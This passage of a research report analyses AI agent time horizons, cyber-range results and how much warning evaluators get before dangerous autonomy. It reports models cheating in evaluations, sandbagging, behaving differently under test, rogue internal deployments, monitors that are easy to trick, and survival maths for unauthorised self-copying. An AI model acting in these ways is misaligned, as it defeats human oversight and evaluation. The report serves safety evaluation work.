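| AISI, February 2026 | 16 minutes at 80% success (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | about 3 hours at 50% success (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months since 2024 |

The doubling times agree fairly well and are close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results for the same period. The horizons are much harder to compare. To go from Peters's 6 minutes to Lyptus's 3 hours in well under a year, the horizon would have had to double more than once every two months, far faster than either study's trend. Much of the difference between the two horizons probably comes from different tasks and token limits.

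AISI has also shortened its estimate of the doubling time, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin, but AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a new trend.

AISI's tasks were too short to measure the newest models' horizons precisely. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon at all.

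Yet even with 40 times as many tokens, both models often failed on The Last Ones, a range that would take an expert 20 hours. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 98% of ten-hour tasks should complete 96% of 20-hour ones. An hour on the range is probably harder for agents than an hour on a single-skill task, perhaps because it contains more steps that depend on one another. A long horizon on separate cyber tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent can complete an operation of the same length.

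### Missing defenders and cheap attempts

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On a real network, detection would add a risk at every step. If defenders had a 5% chance per step of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, even an agent that never made a mistake would complete 32 steps only 19% of the time. Retrying would also be riskier, because each failed try could attract attention.

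Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI. It was smaller than most company networks, had no cloud services or real users, and had one standard Windows protection turned off for technical reasons. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.

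The runs used large token budgets but were not expensive. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median success on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker could afford many attempts at those prices. AISI has found that raising the token budget changes both the measured ability and the apparent pace of progress, which complicates evaluation. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and any cheating that reviewers miss could inflate the scores.

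OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework, and AISI said the Zero Energy results support that rating. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware, without planting any weaknesses. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used products. But it solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

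## Would there be warning before dangerous autonomy?

Dangerous autonomy is the ability to complete, without human help, a long task that could cause severe harm, such as keeping copies of a model running outside its developer's control. Developers and governments would need months to prepare, and would have to do so during the warning time, the period between the first clear measured sign of the ability and the point when agents routinely complete such tasks.

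### The argument for abrupt arrival

When a task has many dependent steps, tests of the whole task can show almost no progress until an agent's per-step reliability is very high. Developers also improve agents in jumps, and one release may add the skill that every earlier attempt lacked. The task could therefore go from almost impossible to fairly easy between one test and the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July, lists among its limitations the chance that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

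Cotra gives a reason to expect a jump specifically at very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide up a month-long project fairly easily. In the extreme case, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. By that estimate, agents would need to complete tasks of about 330 hours instead of 80, which is two doublings later.

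Lifland and colleagues expect a fast arrival because AI is speeding up AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also now expects full automation of that research sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects automation to double or triple the pace of progress. Under a constant hazard, a task takes 16 months to go from 10% to 90% success at METR's November pace. With automation, that would fall to between five and eight months.

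### The argument for warning

The opposing argument has three premises.

1. Agents succeed at shorter versions of a task first. Kwa and colleagues found that human task time strongly predicts success, and that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.
2. Evaluators can measure partial progress, as AISI did when it counted the steps that agents completed in its simulated networks.
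3. Rare success comes well before routine success, by 16 to 26 months at the November pace.

If new models shift the success curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape, agents will reach any given success rate on a task three doublings before they reach it on a task eight times as long. That gives about 11 months' notice at the November pace and 21 months at the older one.

Developers' safety frameworks depend on these premises, because a capability threshold is useful only if tests can detect the ability before it becomes dangerous. Naam doesn't discuss warning time directly, but he claims that agents' time horizons are much longer on benchmarks than in real work, which implies there would be more warning.

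The premises hold best when difficulty is spread evenly over the task. If one step blocks every attempt, success on shorter versions without that step provides little evidence about when the full task will become possible. Even when agents make partial progress, the warning can be short. Within three months, the best agents on AISI's 32-step network attack went from completing half the steps on average to completing the full attack in six out of ten runs.

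### What shortens the warning

The longest measured horizon grew about 2.4-fold in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Under a constant hazard, that growth raises a success rate of s to s^(1/2.4), so a task that Opus 4.5 completed 10% of the time would have gone to 38% in one release. A forecaster using the seven-month doubling time would have expected 17%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, the same growth gives 19%. The measurement is also very uncertain. Even if the figure for Opus 4.5 is exact, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a success rate on that task of anywhere from 11% to 84% under a constant hazard.

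A series of such jumps would still leave some time. Four in a row would raise the success rate from 10% to 38%, 67%, 85% and then 93%, over ten months if the releases kept the same spacing. But an evaluator who makes ten attempts at the 10% stage has a 35% chance of seeing no successes, in which case the first sign would come at 38%.

When retries are cheap, an agent can become dangerous before evaluations reveal it. If an agent has a 1% chance of success per attempt, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker may be able to afford the 229 attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on AISI's hardest network, those 229 attempts would cost about $38,000.

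Tests can also run out of tasks hard enough to measure new models, as METR's suite had begun to do by early 2026. In March Cotra doubted that METR's evaluators could create new software tasks fast enough to measure horizons through the end of the year. They added longer tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of that update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Even a test with hard enough tasks can be imprecise. On the suite METR introduced in January, the upper limit for Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate, so the model could have been more than four months further along the trend at the November pace.

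Agents can also become more capable without a new model. Cotra points out that they had already ported a large game and written a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). These jobs would take people weeks or months, which is far beyond the longest measured horizon. They were unusually well specified, but people were also experimenting with software for running teams of agents. A test on release day can't measure what a model will do with tools built later.

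Outsiders learn about the strongest models late. In July 2026 Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. Mowshowitz calls it "Model 2" in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Kinniment and colleagues' November evaluations cover only public models. On 5 November, METR published its review of how far Anthropic's July models could automate research, 16 weeks after the date the review covered. At the November pace, task length doubles in about that time.

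A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026) warned in March that this could have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests on Opus 4.6. If a model deliberately performed badly on capability tests, there would be no warning, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

### What lengthens it

Dangerous tasks in the real world are messier than tests. At 50% success, benchmark horizons were 13 to 18 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's records of its own work. If a harmful project is as messy as that work, then at the November pace agents would manage it 13 to 15 months after a clean test of the same length. Naam's ratio of 33 at 80% success would imply a delay of 18 months. Some of the gap may come from differences in how METR and OpenAI count human time, and that part would not delay dangerous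 autonomy.

Epoch AI notes that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and may not extend to other work. Agents' ability to carry out plans that depend on judging people or waiting months for results probably lags behind their coding ability. But an intruder breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether a step has worked, so messiness may delay hacking much less than it delays schemes that depend on people.

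Actions that can't be retried also help. An agent that locks itself out of an account or alerts a bank may get no second attempt, so it can't raise a 1% chance of success by trying repeatedly.

The risk of detection at every step also limits how much an agent gains from becoming more reliable. If a is the chance that defenders notice and stop it during any one step, then

P = [p(1 − a)]ⁿ

If defenders have a 1% chance of catching an agent at each step (a = 1%), improving per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the 50% horizon only from 34 steps to 63. Without detection, the same improvement would lengthen it tenfold. Even a perfectly reliable agent would have a 50% horizon of only 69 steps. A failed attempt that defenders notice also serves as a warning. But a may fall as agents learn to hide, and many companies may not monitor agents closely enough to make it large.

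METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined these defences at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR assess the agents they used internally. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), agents at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", running without permission to pursue their own goals. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found overly broad permissions, unmonitored cloud jobs, and monitors that were trivial to trick. But he also found that the models were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage. The companies' main protection at that point was the agents' incompetence, a protection that weakens as agents improve.

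### Harms that need one success and harms that need many

How much warning a success rate gives depends on how many attempts an agent gets. The table shows how that warning varies across assumed numbers of attempts.

| Harm | Assumed opportunities | Success rate needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a usable flaw in public software, working offline | 1,000 attempts | 0.07% per attempt |
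| Copying a model's weights out of a company that is watching | 3 attempts | 21% per attempt |
| Attacking a plant that would disconnect after one alarm | 1 attempt | 50% |
| Keeping one unauthorised copy running for a year | 52 weeks, all of which must go well | 98.7% per week |

For tasks of equal length under a constant hazard, raising the success rate from 0.07% to 21% takes 2.2 doublings, or about eight months at the November pace. Raising it to 50% takes about a year. Waiting for a 50% success rate would therefore be reasonable for the attack on the plant, but an evaluator who did so for the software flaw would be about a year late.

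Copying can move a harm up the table, because an agent doesn't need long unbroken reliability if it can replace copies faster than people remove them. Suppose each unauthorised copy of a model has a 10% chance of being shut down in a given week. A single copy would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a year. If each copy also has a 12% chance per week of setting up another, the expected number of copies grows by 2% a week. One copy and its descendants would still usually die out, but a group that began with ten would have a more than 80% chance of surviving indefinitely.

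Some harms can build up gradually across many small acts. Anthropic's report has a separate entry for "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model quietly does worse than it could across many pieces of work. If a model weakened safety research this way, each act could pass for an ordinary mistake, and time horizons would offer almost no warning because the model would not need to complete any long chain of steps.

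The report also separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. A developer can treat the first incident of a reversible harm as the warning and still respond, but for an irreversible harm the warning has to come from tests.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities require stronger safeguards. Under the policy Anthropic had in October 2025, the company would take on additional commitments on misalignment if a model crossed a threshold for autonomy, as it explained when it released its first report on the subject.

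To allow for delay, developers set thresholds below the level they consider dangerous. For Claude 3, in March 2024, Anthropic's warning level was a success rate of at least 10% on half of a set of tasks related to self-replication. In October 2024 Anthropic added a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. On METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, GPT-5 reached two hours in August 2025, and by February 2026, six months later, Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours.

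In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning. With a constant hazard and a seven-month doubling time, the success rate on a task would rise from 10% to 18% in three months. At the November pace it would rise to 27%, so the same schedule now leaves a smaller margin.

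Some thresholds can only confirm a change that has already happened. OpenAI's 2025 framework rated a model "Critical" for self-improvement if it was a superhuman research agent, or if, for several months, it had cut the time needed for a generation of model improvements to a fifth of what it was in 2024. OpenAI called the second criterion a lagging indicator.

Anthropic uses automated AI research as an "early proxy" for the ability to automate research in any field, according to METR (2026). METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found its evidence too weak to support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that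 the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version the company called exceeding 2 plausible, although it thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimates were too close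 to the threshold and too imprecise for either organisation to tell whether the models had crossed it.

A developer won't necessarily pause when its model crosses a threshold. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't show that risks are under control. He added that a separate compliance framework has no binding rules for models used inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility. Both can be right, but a warning is less useful if nobody has committed in advance to act on it.

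### Safety that depends on weakness

The clearest sign that evaluations have not stayed ahead is METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

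The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the company's review. METR (2025) had accepted that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In May 2026 it gave a similar reason for accepting Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 and automated research.

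A safety argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities has to be made again with every release, because it can be sound for one model and fail for its successor. At the November pace, horizons roughly doubled between July, the date the report covered, and METR's last review of the report. Good monitoring might still work on a stronger model.

### The earliest measurable signs

Per-step error rates can show progress while success on the whole task is still practically zero. An agent with 99% per-step reliability almost never completes a 1,000-step task, but testing it on 10,000 separate steps, the equivalent of ten full runs, would measure its 1% error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. To complete the task 10% of the time, the agent would need to reduce its error rate to 0.23%. If the error rate halved every 3.6 months, the evaluator would have between seven and eight months'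 warning before the agent reached that level of success.

An average error rate can hide one impossible step, so evaluators should also list the steps that no model can do. When a new model can do the last of these steps, the whole task may suddenly become feasible.

Recovery rates are easier to overlook. If an agent goes from repairing 90% of its errors to repairing 95%, its horizon doubles, but a test of single steps would show no change. Evaluators can measure recovery by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many it repairs, and how many new errors each one causes before it is repaired. A few hundred planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish 90% from 95%. This may be the most valuable of the missing measurements, especially for agents near the point where they repair errors as fast as those errors cause new ones.

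Testing agents on tasks a fraction as long as the dangerous one requires fewer assumptions about what counts as a step. The next table shows what an evaluator would see on these shorter tasks when an agent completes the full task 1% of the time.

| Length of the test | Success under a constant hazard | Success on a logistic curve (slope 0.6) | Lead over the full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 1% | 1% | none |
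| One half | 10% | 1.8% | 3.6 months |
| One quarter | 32% | 3.2% | 7 months |
| One eighth | 56% | 6% | 11 months |

The last column shows how much sooner models reach any given success rate on the short test than on the full-length task, at the November pace. At the fast end of METR's interval for the doubling time, the lead from a test one-eighth as long drops to about six months. That lead spans three doublings, and one release as large as the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would cover more than one of them.

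For a harmful project that would take a person six months, or about 1,000 hours, a test one-eighth as long would take 125 hours, much longer than most tasks METR has timed with people. Leading models have a horizon of about 40 hours, which is 4.6 doublings short of an even chance on a clean 1,000-hour task. At the November pace, those doublings would take about 17 months, or 10 to 23 months within METR's interval. Evaluators would have to start building and timing the 125-hour tests now, because at the same pace models will have an even chance of passing them in about six months.
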